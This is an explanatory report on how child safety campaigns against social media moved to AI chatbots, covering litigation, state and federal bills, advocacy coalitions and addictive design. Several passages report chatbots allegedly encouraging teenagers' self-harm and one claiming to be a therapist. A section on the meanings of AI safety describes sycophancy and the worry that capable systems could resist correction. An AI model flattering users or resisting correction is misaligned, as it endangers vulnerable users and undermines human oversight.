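# How child safety campaigns against social media are reshaping AI governance

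## Background: the campaign against social media and the arrival of chatbots

Parents, plaintiffs' lawyers, advocacy groups and legislators, chiefly in the United States, have campaigned to hold companies such as Meta, TikTok and Snap responsible for harm to their young users. The campaign took its present form in 2021. From late 2024 many of the same people turned to artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots, and they now play a large part in AI governance, the laws, court rulings and company rules that steer the development and use of AI. They had developed their arguments against social media, where they faced two legal obstacles, Section 230 and the First Amendment. Those obstacles explain much about the chatbot laws and lawsuits that followed.

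### From privacy to product safety

For two decades the main federal law on children online was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It requires operators of websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information if the service is for children or the operator knows that the user is a child. Bloomberg Law's *Child Online Safety Laws* (2026) describes the act as outdated and notes that it applies only to children under 13. The large platforms set 13 as their minimum age, but in a survey of 10,092 adolescents aged 11 to 15, cited in the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), 63.8% of those under 13 said they used social media. COPPA also covers only data, not how a platform arranges its feed or whether a product harms its users.

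That question became central in the autumn of 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed internal documents. One of the leaked studies, according to KFF Health News' *Facebook Targets Youth Despite Mental Health Harm, Whistleblower Testifies*, was a survey of teenage girls in Britain. KQED reported that 13.5% of girls said Instagram made thoughts of suicide worse, and that 17% said it made eating disorders worse. Those percentages reflect what girls believed was causing their problems and do not measure the app's actual effect. The company's decision to play down the harm in public while it had such research probably damaged it more than the findings did.

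In testimony that Senator Richard Blumenthal's office published as *Blumenthal Questions Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen*, Haugen also told senators that engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is to react to them, could lead a child from healthy recipes to material promoting anorexia in a very short time. Her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), compared Facebook with tobacco companies, cars before seat belts and opioid makers, all cases in which the government eventually stepped in over a dangerous product. She told Congress that changes to privacy law or Section 230 would not be enough, and asked for outside access to Facebook's data, without which no regulator could audit the company independently.

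Lawyers picked up the comparison within weeks. On November 15, 2021, Matthew Bergman announced the Social Media Victims Law Center (2021). His previous firm represented people with mesothelioma, the cancer caused by asbestos. The new firm would use product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from unreasonably dangerous goods. Bergman reasoned that if juries made companies pay for harm to children, the companies would have a financial motive to make their products safer. The firm now has more than 2,500 clients, according to Lewis & Clark Law School, where Bergman teaches, and OpenAI is among the companies they accuse.

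Legislators worked in parallel. In 2022 California passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code, modelled on a British code from the year before. It required online services that children were likely to use to set strong privacy defaults and to assess whether their design could harm children. In Congress the leading bill was the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would have placed a duty of care on platforms. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, in a package with an update of COPPA, but the House never voted on it. *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026), a history and policy programme from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes the states as the centre of activity since then. Bloomberg Law counts nearly 20 states that have enacted laws on children's privacy and safety online since 2022. Some require a parent's consent before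 a minor opens an account. Virginia set a default limit of one hour a day on each service. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, has challenged many of these laws in court, often before they took effect.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230, a 1996 provision titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, bars treating a provider of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else supplied. Suppose a teenager injures herself after watching videos that encourage self-harm. If her parents sue the platform for carrying the videos, the court will usually dismiss the claim because it depends on treating the platform as the publisher of other people's material. The case then ends before the parents can demand internal documents, which are often the best evidence in this kind of litigation.

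Plaintiffs could get around the legal protection for publishers of user content by challenging a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, decided in May 2021, parents sued over a car crash that killed their children, who had been using Snapchat's Speed Filter. The parents argued that the filter, which displayed the user's speed, encouraged reckless driving. The law firm Benesch discusses the case as an early test of negligent design claims against social media. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the claim go ahead. Fazlullah and colleagues explain that Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product did not depend on anything users had posted or on its role as a publisher.

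*Lemmon* was an unusually simple case, because Snap made the filter itself and the parents had no complaint about anybody's post. Recommendation feeds are harder, because the company may have designed the feed, but it delivers other people's videos, and parents' complaints are often about both. Ben Sperry of the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a critic of the lawsuits, argues that they recast editorial choices as product defects to avoid both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Courts have not settled the matter. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a change in how plaintiffs frame their claims more than a retreat from Section 230. Claims that treat a service as a publisher still meet a strong defence, while claims about design or safety features have sometimes gone forward.

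The second obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects speech against government interference and can limit damages suits as well as statutes. Much depends on which of two tests a court applies. A law that singles out speech because of its subject or message faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must prove a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive means would serve it. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, under which an important interest is enough, provided that the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Minors also have speech rights, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to them.

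Many of the states' laws have failed in the trial courts, often because of their drafting. Virginia's time limit exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports, entertainment or online shopping. A federal judge concluded that these exemptions favoured some subjects over others, applied strict scrutiny and found the law probably unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). California's design code has lost twice on appeal. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that the code's required reports on potential harm would compel speech, because companies would have to give opinions about which content was bad for children. In 2026 the same court found the code's limits on using children's data too vague, because the code did not explain what would be "materially detrimental" to a child.

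Laws about design have done better in court, though unevenly. California's SB 976 forbids platforms to give minors an "addictive feed" without parental consent (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs landmark bill to protect kids from social media addiction*, 2024). The Ninth Circuit found the law's definition of covered services content-neutral. Florida bars children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms with addictive features, and in November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit allowed the state to enforce that law while the case continued. The court reasoned that Florida had defined the platforms by their form of expression, not their subject matter.

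An Arkansas statute shows the limit of this strategy. It prohibited designs that a platform knew, or should have known, would cause a user to buy drugs, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. Arkansas argued that the law regulated results, not content. The judge disagreed about the first three results and applied strict scrutiny, because a company could avoid them only by changing which posts it showed. That finding did not cover addiction. One can describe compulsive use without mentioning what the user was looking at, which is much harder with an eating disorder. This partly explains why campaigners came to talk so much about addiction.

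Overcoming one of these obstacles can make the other harder to overcome. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms make expressive choices when they select and order posts for a curated feed. A few weeks later, the Third Circuit relied on that reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok*. It held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression rather than information from somebody else, so Section 230 did not cover them. *What Teen Accounts Show About Platform Design and Liability* (Ratcliff, 2026) describes the decision as a potential way around the statute. But the First Amendment protects a company's own expression, so a plaintiff who avoids Section 230 this way may strengthen the company's First Amendment defence.

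### Chatbots and the models behind them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Further training, often on people's ratings of its answers, enables it to hold a conversation. Fazlullah and colleagues stress that, because nobody writes the individual replies, developers cannot predict a given response with certainty or fully explain it afterwards, which matters for safety.

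Companies sell the technology in two main forms. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, Nomi or many of the characters on Character.AI, has a name and a personality and sustains a human-like relationship with a user over time. It may act as a friend, a lover or a fictional hero. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a tool for many tasks, including homework, programming and search. The distinction depends partly on how a person uses the product. A student who opens an assistant for help with chemistry can end up confiding in it every night, and nothing in the underlying model prevents this. Lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers now involve both kinds of chatbot.

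Chatbots also changed the legal position. Harmful words on social media usually came from another user, but a chatbot's words come from the company's own system. This matters because Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, distinguished between extraction and generation in Fortune (2025). A system that quotes snippets and sources, as a search engine does, may keep its immunity, but a chatbot that composes a new reply for each user looks much more like an author. That is a prediction about how courts will read the statute, and none had ruled on the question when the article appeared in October 2025. *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the Congressional Research Service, also treats the question as open.

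The First Amendment is harder to avoid. A chatbot's replies are words, and people have a right to receive information as well as to speak. A law that forbids chatbots to discuss certain subjects with minors also resembles the content rules that courts have struck down. Fazlullah and colleagues, who favour such restrictions, concede that it is unclear what level of scrutiny courts would apply to limits on AI companions.

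### Three meanings of "AI safety"

When child safety advocates began to speak of AI safety, others had already used the phrase for years to mean something else. It now covers at least three aims. The first is protecting users from the product they are using, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to attempt suicide. Advocates brought this meaning from their campaign against social media, and it fits consumer law well because there is a seller, a customer and an injury.

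A second aim is to prevent misuse, where the user creates the danger and the victim is usually someone else. The product may be working as the user wants. Examples include fraud, sexual images made from photographs of real children and, at the extreme, help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid.

The third is keeping control of AI systems. Alignment is the problem of making a system reliably pursue what its designers and users intend. It is difficult because training rewards behaviour that scores well, which may not be what anyone wanted. A mild example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It can develop when people reward agreeable answers. The more serious worry is that a much more capable system, acting on its own over long periods, could pursue unintended goals and resist correction. Frontier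 risk means large-scale danger from the most capable models, chiefly catastrophic misuse and loss of human control.

These aims overlap. Sycophancy, for example, is a failure of alignment, and it also endangers the user when that user is a suicidal teenager. But the laws are mostly separate. Fazlullah and colleagues use the term "AI safety" for two sets of rules in California and New York. One set, the 2025 statutes, requires developers of frontier models to make disclosures and protect whistleblowers. The other requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as machines and refer people in crisis to help. A company could comply fully with either set and do nothing about the danger the other addresses.

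### Timeline of the move to chatbots

Fazlullah and colleagues and the California State Assembly document many of the main events.

- October 2024: Megan Garcia sues Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.
- May 2025: A federal judge in Florida allows the Garcia case to proceed.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.
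- August 2025: The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.
- Autumn 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes AB 1064, a bill to restrict companion chatbots for minors.
- October 2025: Character.AI announces that it will bar minors from open-ended chats.
- November 2025: The Social Media Victims Law Center files seven cases against OpenAI, as Lewis & Clark Law School notes in *The lawyer suing social media companies on behalf of kids* (2025).
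- December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers restrictive.
- January 2026: Common Sense Media and OpenAI replace their rival California ballot proposals on children and AI with a joint one.
- February 2026: Supporters of the joint proposal put off the ballot and take the matter to the California legislature.
- March 2026: A Los Angeles jury returns its verdict in a trial over the design of social media platforms.
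- By late August 2026: The House has passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes a version of KOSA, according to the Congressional Research Service.

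## The organizations and parents who took up AI

The sociological concept of social movement spillover, the passing of people, tactics and ideas from one movement to another, helps in tracing the move from social media to AI. Meyer and Whittier introduced the term in 1994, in a study of how the women's movement had influenced the American peace movement. Peace groups had, for example, adopted feminist ways of organizing that avoided hierarchy. Meyer and Whittier suggested that spillover happens through four mechanisms: coalitions between organizations, overlapping communities of activists, shared personnel, and broader changes in the environment outside the movements.

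In sociology, a movement's frame is its account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what to do about it. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) named frame extension as one of four ways movements connect their frames with the beliefs of people they hope to recruit. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) says a movement extends its frame when it presents its interests as reaching beyond its original concerns to issues that potential supporters presumably care about. Frame bridging links two compatible frames that had no organizational connection. A child safety group that adds chatbots to its agenda is extending its frame, while an alliance between that group and people who fear human extinction from AI looks more like bridging.

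A claim of spillover requires evidence of a channel, such as a lawyer or a coalition that worked on both issues. For frame extension, the account of the problem must stay recognizably the same when it covers the new technology. Ring-Ramirez and Earl point out in *Spillover Through Shared Agendas* that nearly all research on spillover begins with movements that the researchers already expect to show it. Anyone who studies only social media campaigners who moved to AI will likewise find a connection in every case.

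### Parents and their lawyers

On a video call in about 2024, Megan Garcia told a group of bereaved parents how her son Sewell had compulsively used a Character.AI chatbot in the months before his death. Most of the other parents blamed social media for their children's deaths. Among them was Julianna Arnold, whose 17-year-old daughter died in 2022 after a man she had met on Instagram gave her fentanyl. "We knew then that AI was our issue, too," Arnold recalled in *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety*, a March 2026 New York Times report carried by The Star.

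Arnold had already lobbied in Washington for the Kids Online Safety Act. After the bill failed in the House, she and nine other families founded Parents Rise in early 2025 to work on state laws as well, and parents who blamed chatbots sought out groups like hers. She says the two causes involve the "same problems, just called a different technology." Her comparison is a clear case of frame extension, but it leaves out that Instagram had put her daughter in contact with a dangerous man, while Garcia's son was talking only to a chatbot.

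Lawyers took up AI at about the same time. In Garcia's suit, the Social Media Victims Law Center worked with the Tech Justice Law Project, which brings and supports cases against technology companies. The Center for Humane Technology, known for its criticism of social media design, gave expert advice. The Tech Justice Law Project's announcement, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, presented the case as an extension of familiar social media harms. But Meetali Jain, the project's director, also called the harms "new, novel, and, honestly, terrifying." The lawyers needed both claims because the similarity let them reuse a theory of product liability, while the novelty gave a court a reason to think that the old defences might not apply.

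In December 2024 the two legal groups sued Character.AI again, on behalf of two families in Texas. One of the mothers, identified only by her initials, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In *Testimony of A.F.*, A.F. (2025) said that Garcia had given her the courage to go to court. Her case suggests that not all AI campaigners are social media campaigners with a new target, because her son had no access to social media. She had limited his screen time and used parental controls, but she told the senators that he began to harm himself within months of starting to use the app. Her demands, however, came from the earlier campaign. She asked for a children's online safety law covering generative AI as well as social media, and for the same liability that makers of unsafe consumer goods face. She also wanted neutral third parties to certify AI tools before release.

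Some people have roles in more than one part of this network. Jennie DeSerio, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide in 2022 after exposure to harmful content on social media, works with the Social Media Victims Law Center and co-founded Parents Rise, according to her Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Jennie DeSerio*. Other groups organize the testimony. ParentsTogether Action finds families harmed online, trains them to speak to the media and supports them when they tell their stories, according to its *Online Safety Landing Page*. The cases the public hears about are therefore a selection and a poor guide to how common each harm is, though such help doesn't make the stories less true.

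The fight over state AI laws drew the parents further into AI politics. In July 2025 parents from the social media campaign thanked the senators who had removed a proposed ban on enforcing those laws, then urged congressional leaders not to revive it. When a new attempt at a ban came in December, parents projected the words "Don't Let AI Buy the Government" onto the National Gallery of Art in Washington. The Star reports that staff for John Thune, the Senate majority leader, met them but would not say whether he supported their cause, and that other lawmakers declined to meet. *Advocates tell US state AGs the next frontier in addictive harms* (Hughes and Swift, 2025) reports that on December 8 social media safety advocates told a conference of state attorneys general that children's use of chatbots was the new fight for online safety.

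By April 2026 the chatbot parents were leading campaigns of their own. Garcia, Adam Raine's parents and Mandi Furniss, another mother, wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees in support of the GUARD Act, which aims to keep companion chatbots away from minors. Hundreds of people added their names, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*. In the letter, the parents objected to proposals that left most of the work to parents. Their target was fairly clearly the rival CHATBOT Act, though they did not name it. That bill would have companies build family accounts and had OpenAI's approval. Benford and Snow list disputes over "purity" and "turf" among the hazards of frame extension. In this dispute, people who agreed that chatbots endangered children disagreed about which bill was strong enough to support.

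### The established groups and their money

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit best known for telling parents which films and apps suit which ages, began working on AI before any of these lawsuits. In January 2024, nine months before Garcia sued, it announced a partnership with OpenAI on guidelines and educational material for families, as reported in THE Journal's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024). James Steyer, the group's founder, took a much friendlier tone than the lawsuits, speaking of AI's "positive impact on all teens and families."

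Common Sense Media made its largest commitment on May 5, 2026, when it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to set safety standards for AI products that children use, test the products and publish the results (Common Sense Media, 2026). The institute has an annual budget of $20 million, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with the institute's head, Bruce Reed. Reed brought experience of frontier AI policy to the child safety movement. He advised Common Sense on technology policy from 2015 to 2020, then joined the Biden White House, where he led work on the president's AI executive order and obtained voluntary commitments from frontier developers. He returned to Common Sense in March 2025.

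Reed told Hendrix that about a dozen national AI safety institutes already study national security and existential risks, but that none concentrates on immediate harm to children. Common Sense's own work, however, extends beyond children's products. It supported California's 2025 transparency law for frontier models, which Reed acknowledged "wasn't aimed at kids". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known voices on loss of control of AI, took part in its Copenhagen meeting that May, according to Common Sense Media's *Leaders Gather for Inaugural Copenhagen Youth AI Summit*.

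Some of the institute's money comes from the industry it examines. Its launch funders included Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, alongside the Walton Family Foundation and several investors. The Bezos Family Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation appear on a later list of funders. Common Sense Media discloses on the institute's website that some funders make products the institute tests. Reed says companies have no influence over tests or publication, and the rules exclude current employees of funders from the advisory board.

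Its record so far partly supports that answer. Common Sense had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", and had judged several other products unacceptable for children. In October 2026 it reported that most of the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens had failed and that the chatbot did not alert parents when teenagers discussed self-harm, according to KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards*. Publishing bad results about a funder's product is better evidence of independence than a written policy. But this doesn't establish whether funding affects which questions the institute studies, or the bargains its parent organization makes elsewhere, such as the ballot agreement with OpenAI announced in Common Sense Media (2026).

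The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of the largest technology companies, shows frame extension in its daily work. Its *Youth Online Safety* page intersperses statements on the social media trials with endorsements of chatbot bills. In April 2026 the group joined a coalition of more than 60 groups behind the GUARD Act. The same month, it and 13 other organizations, including both children's online safety groups and AI safety groups, wrote to Democratic members of Congress asking them to disavow support from AI industry political committees. A joint letter is a modest form of coalition, but it fits Meyer and Whittier's description. In May the group went beyond young users and called on Congress to act over reports that ChatGPT had advised the gunman in an attack at Florida State University, a case where the danger was misuse and the people at risk were not the ones using the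 chatbot.

### The conservative coalition

Campaigns on children and technology had long drawn support from both parties, but in March 2026 some of the conservative campaigners formed a separate organization focused on AI, the Alliance for a Better Future. It brought together nine groups, including the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Institute for Family Studies and American Principles Project. Janet Kelly is its chief executive, and Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, chairs its policy council. The alliance expected to spend at least $10 million during 2026. *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) traces the organization to earlier battles over online child safety. The alliance's launch video used parents' testimony to Congress about chatbots.

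*Pro-family coalition launches to shield children from AI dangers* (2026), from alliance member Institute for Family Studies, described the alliance as a response to technology companies and investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that had put $100 million into a political committee opposed to state regulation. This is a partisan's account of its opponents' motives, but it suggests that a well-funded common opponent, as well as inheritance, could have brought the groups together. The launch reports give the alliance's planned spending but don't name its donors.

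It also frames the issue differently from Parents Rise. Kelly speaks of AI built on "American values, not just Silicon Valley values" and says policy should protect workers and creators as well as children. Harms to children are the most urgent examples in a wider argument about family and culture. A.F.'s testimony suggests why the subject matters to such groups. She told senators that the chatbot had turned her son against his church and his parents, which a conservative family organization would consider a serious harm even if no physical harm followed.

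### AI safety groups adopt children's harms

For about a decade, donors worried about catastrophic AI risk focused on elite institutions. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and grants that placed people in AI laboratories, universities and government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. By 2026 several organizations had decided they also needed public support. But research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, behind job losses and effects on human relationships.

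The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, organized an appeal in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories ranging from Hinton, an AI pioneer, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. By March 2026, the institute was also working on harm from companion chatbots. Its *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* links to news items from that month about a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign called Protect What's Human and a partnership with the state of Florida. The Florida project was to train crisis counsellors and create a form for families to report harm from AI companions.

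Encode, a youth-led organization, had made the connection earlier. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while still in high school, to oppose the use of algorithms in California bail decisions. In 2024 Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk from frontier models that Governor Newsom vetoed. In January 2025 it joined the Tech Justice Law Project in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about the marketing of the companion app Replika. Encode had worked on young people and algorithms from the beginning, so it is hard to argue that it took its interest in companion apps from anyone else.

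*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the fullest statement of the combined agenda. The Future of Life Institute convened the groups that wrote it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. They drafted it over several meetings and settled the text in New Orleans in late January (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The public list of signatories has 908 individuals and 313 organizations. Bengio and Bannon signed, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft.

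One part of the declaration would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. This part also calls for off-switches and opposes systems that replicate or improve themselves. Another part would forbid companies from exploiting children through emotional attachment. It also calls for testing chatbots before release for their effect on suicidal thoughts, and opposes designs that create compulsive use through "sycophantic validation". One clause combines the two agendas, with criminal penalties for executives responsible either for prohibited systems aimed at children or for catastrophic harm.

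Benford and Snow's idea of bridging fits the declaration, because signatories could keep their own reasons for supporting it. The Philadelphia Inquirer observes that the new allies do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American labour federation, endorsed only the declaration's "spirit" and attached a statement that put workers at the centre and rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

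The organizers supported the declaration with a survey of 1,004 likely voters, described in Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). Of those surveyed, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The closeness of these figures is compatible with the Seismic Foundation's finding, because the survey asked people to choose between opposing statements. Someone can prefer caution about superintelligence when asked and still care much more about jobs or children. The survey's sponsor also had an interest in the answers.

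### Tobacco, cars and experiments

The parents in The Star's report wanted a reckoning like Big Tobacco's. In the 1990s leaked documents showed that cigarette makers had known nicotine was addictive while denying it in public. State attorneys general sued to recover the cost of treating smokers, and in 1998 the largest manufacturers settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising to young people. The story appeals to campaigners because in it litigation exposes the documents and then achieves what legislatures would not.

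The internal documents Haugen disclosed had made the comparison with tobacco fairly natural for Facebook, but it is weaker for chatbots. ChatGPT had existed for less than two years when Garcia sued, so no company could have concealed decades of research on its effects, although the Texas complaint alleges that Character.AI's founders and Google knew of the dangers. Another difference is that cigarettes cause disease through ordinary use and have no safe version, while a chatbot may help one teenager with algebra and encourage another to cut himself, and engineers can change how it responds.

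Perhaps for that reason, campaigners often prefer comparisons with other products. A.F. compared safeguards for AI with seat belts, which had not stopped innovation in cars. Common Sense modelled its institute on crash-test ratings, while the Pro-Human declaration compares chatbots with drugs. These analogies matter because, as Benford and Snow note, how a movement identifies a problem tends to narrow the solutions that seem reasonable. If a companion chatbot is like a cigarette, the obvious policy is to keep it from minors, which is roughly the GUARD Act's approach. Treating it like a car leads to standards and published ratings, and children can still use it. Treating it like a drug would be stricter in one respect, because a drug maker has to prove safety before the first sale.

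Critics also accuse companies of experimenting on children. "Our children are not experiments," A.F. told the Senate, and her complaint accused Google of supporting a plan to experiment on American kids. Reed said that children should not be "the crash dummies", as he thinks they were for social media. The accusation concerns both a lack of testing and a lack of consent. It has some force for chatbots, because developers can't predict every reply and do learn about failures from public use. But adults didn't agree to be test subjects either. The argument is stronger for children because a 14-year-old can't properly consent, which supports stricter rules for minors but doesn't settle how much testing would be enough for anyone.

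The broadest of the inherited arguments is that society should not repeat its mistake with social media. Vivek Murthy, the former surgeon general, used it at the institute's launch, and a similar slogan appeared in the headline of Luscombe (2026), *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI*, which covered a Common Sense summit that October. Benford and Snow argue that a frame mobilizes people more readily when it matches their everyday experience, which helps explain the argument's appeal to parents, most of whom already know Instagram. But people who use the phrase may disagree about whether "the mistake" was slow legislation, careless companies or inadequate testing. When Hendrix asked whether it was already too late, Reed replied that the country was "in the process of making the same mistake" and singled out Washington's absence.

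Comparing chatbots to social media feeds also draws attention to what they have in common, such as compulsive use. The comparison is less useful for addressing chatbots that claim to be therapists, as Garcia's lawyers alleged a Character.AI chatbot did.

### Who would have acted anyway?

The Social Media Victims Law Center most clearly owes its AI work to the campaign against social media. Without that campaign, the firm would not have existed, and its legal theory would not have been ready when Garcia needed a lawyer. Another firm might have taken her case, but probably later and with less experience suing technology companies. Parents Rise also grew directly out of the earlier campaign, but Arnold had decided that AI was her issue before she founded the group, so it did not have to extend an existing mission to cover AI.

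Common Sense Media would almost certainly have taken up AI even if Garcia's son had not died. It had reviewed each new medium for children for two decades, and it reached its agreement with OpenAI before his death. The founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, were giving a widely watched talk on the dangers of generative AI by March 2023, and they cited social media as a warning from the start. Fairplay, an advocacy group that campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act, started even earlier. In 2015, under its former name, the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, it opposed a talking Barbie that recorded children's speech and sent it to a server to select a reply.

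State attorneys general also did not need the advocates to alert them in December 2025, because 54 attorneys general of states and territories had signed a letter in September 2023 warning of a "race against time" to protect children from AI. The letter, which the Texas complaint quotes, concerned exploitation, an older law enforcement problem, and appeared more than a year before the first chatbot suicide case. By the autumn of 2025, 64% of teenagers in a Pew Research Center survey said they used chatbots. With so many young users, legislators would have faced demands for protection even if nobody had campaigned against Instagram.

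The social media campaign probably influenced what these groups asked for more than whether they took an interest in AI. Common Sense offered guidelines and education in January 2024. Two years later it was backing a measure to require age assurance and parental controls and to restrict emotional manipulation, all of which had close precedents in proposals for social media.

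## Addictive design and its counterpart in chatbots

Campaigners against social media use the term "addictive design" for features that keep people on a product longer than they meant to stay. Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap, and a personalized feed picks posts using data about the user. Campaigners also talk about variable rewards, or unpredictable pleasures, such as one very funny video after several dull ones. That idea comes from laboratory experiments in which animals pressed a lever more persistently when food came unpredictably than when it came every time.

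A chatbot has no page to scroll, so people who apply the term "addictive design" to chatbots mean other features. In a statement on chatbots for teenagers, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) argued that design choices that make chatbots human-like and "overly compliant and complimentary" encourage dependency. The project calls the result "artificial intimacy".

### Addiction, habit and heavy use

New York defines addictive design by a platform's features and doesn't require evidence that anyone is addicted. The New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions* (2024) counts a feed as addictive if it selects or orders media "generated or shared by users" using information about the viewer or the viewer's device, with exceptions for search results, private messages and accounts the user chose to follow. A platform that used a girl's viewing history to keep diet videos away from her would apparently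 still be running an addictive feed. A later statute, the New York State Senate's *Section 1520 Definitions* (2026), lists autoplay and infinite scroll alongside such feeds as "addictive features". The restrictions on feeds take effect on January 25, 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*.

The European Union is trying to define addictive design by its effect. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that two proposals from the autumn of 2026 are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. They are the KIDS Act, which shares its name with the American bill, and the Digital Fairness Act. According to press reports summarized in Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a draft of the Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let users switch off features that induce compulsive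 or excessive use. The draft also covered AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong interaction. New York's wording would not cover these systems because it refers to users' media.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, called addictive design a "made-up category". It objected that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder, and that a definition based on "excessive" use could include books and television. The objection is serious for a law that defines addictive design by its effects, because somebody has to decide how much use is excessive. It has less force against New York's approach, which uses "addictive" only as a label for a list of features. Consumer law can also apply without a diagnosis. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*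 that the Act would make clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". Rules on unfair commercial practices could then apply to a chatbot design that keeps a customer talking, even if the customer buys nothing more.

Clinicians use "addiction" more narrowly, for a loss of control over a behaviour that a person continues despite serious harm. The World Health Organization recognizes gambling and gaming disorders but no social media disorder. A habit is much milder, a behaviour that a familiar cue triggers with little thought, like opening Instagram while waiting for a bus. Heavy use refers only to time spent, so a student who spends four hours a day on coursework with ChatGPT may have no problem. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) cites a test that separates problematic use from frequent use by its negative consequences,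 loss of control and displacement of valued activities.

Regulators can rarely observe loss of control directly, so they look for signs of it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticized TikTok for disregarding how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. Use at night is the better sign of a problem because it probably replaces sleep, while opening an app often may be just a habit.

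### How a feed ranks posts

Engagement optimization means designing or training a product to increase how long or how often people use it. When a user opens a social media app, software typically gathers a large set of candidate posts for the feed. For each post, a statistical model estimates the probability that the user will take various actions, such as watching to the end, commenting or sharing. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight that reflects how much it values the action, adds up the results and shows the highest-scoring posts first. The software then records what the user does, and the company trains the model on those records to improve its predictions.

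Suppose a platform gives one point for finishing a video and five for commenting. A girl who likes cooking has a 40% chance of finishing a recipe video and a 1% chance of commenting on it, for a score of 0.40 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.45. She has a 35% chance of finishing an extreme diet video and an 8% chance of commenting on it, for a score of 0.75. The platform shows her the diet video first, although she is less likely to finish it, because people argue in the comments. If she watches it, the model will raise its estimates for similar videos. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting her to see diet videos. The score doesn't account for whether she will be glad she watched, although a platform could add that by surveying its users.

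### How a chatbot comes to hold a user

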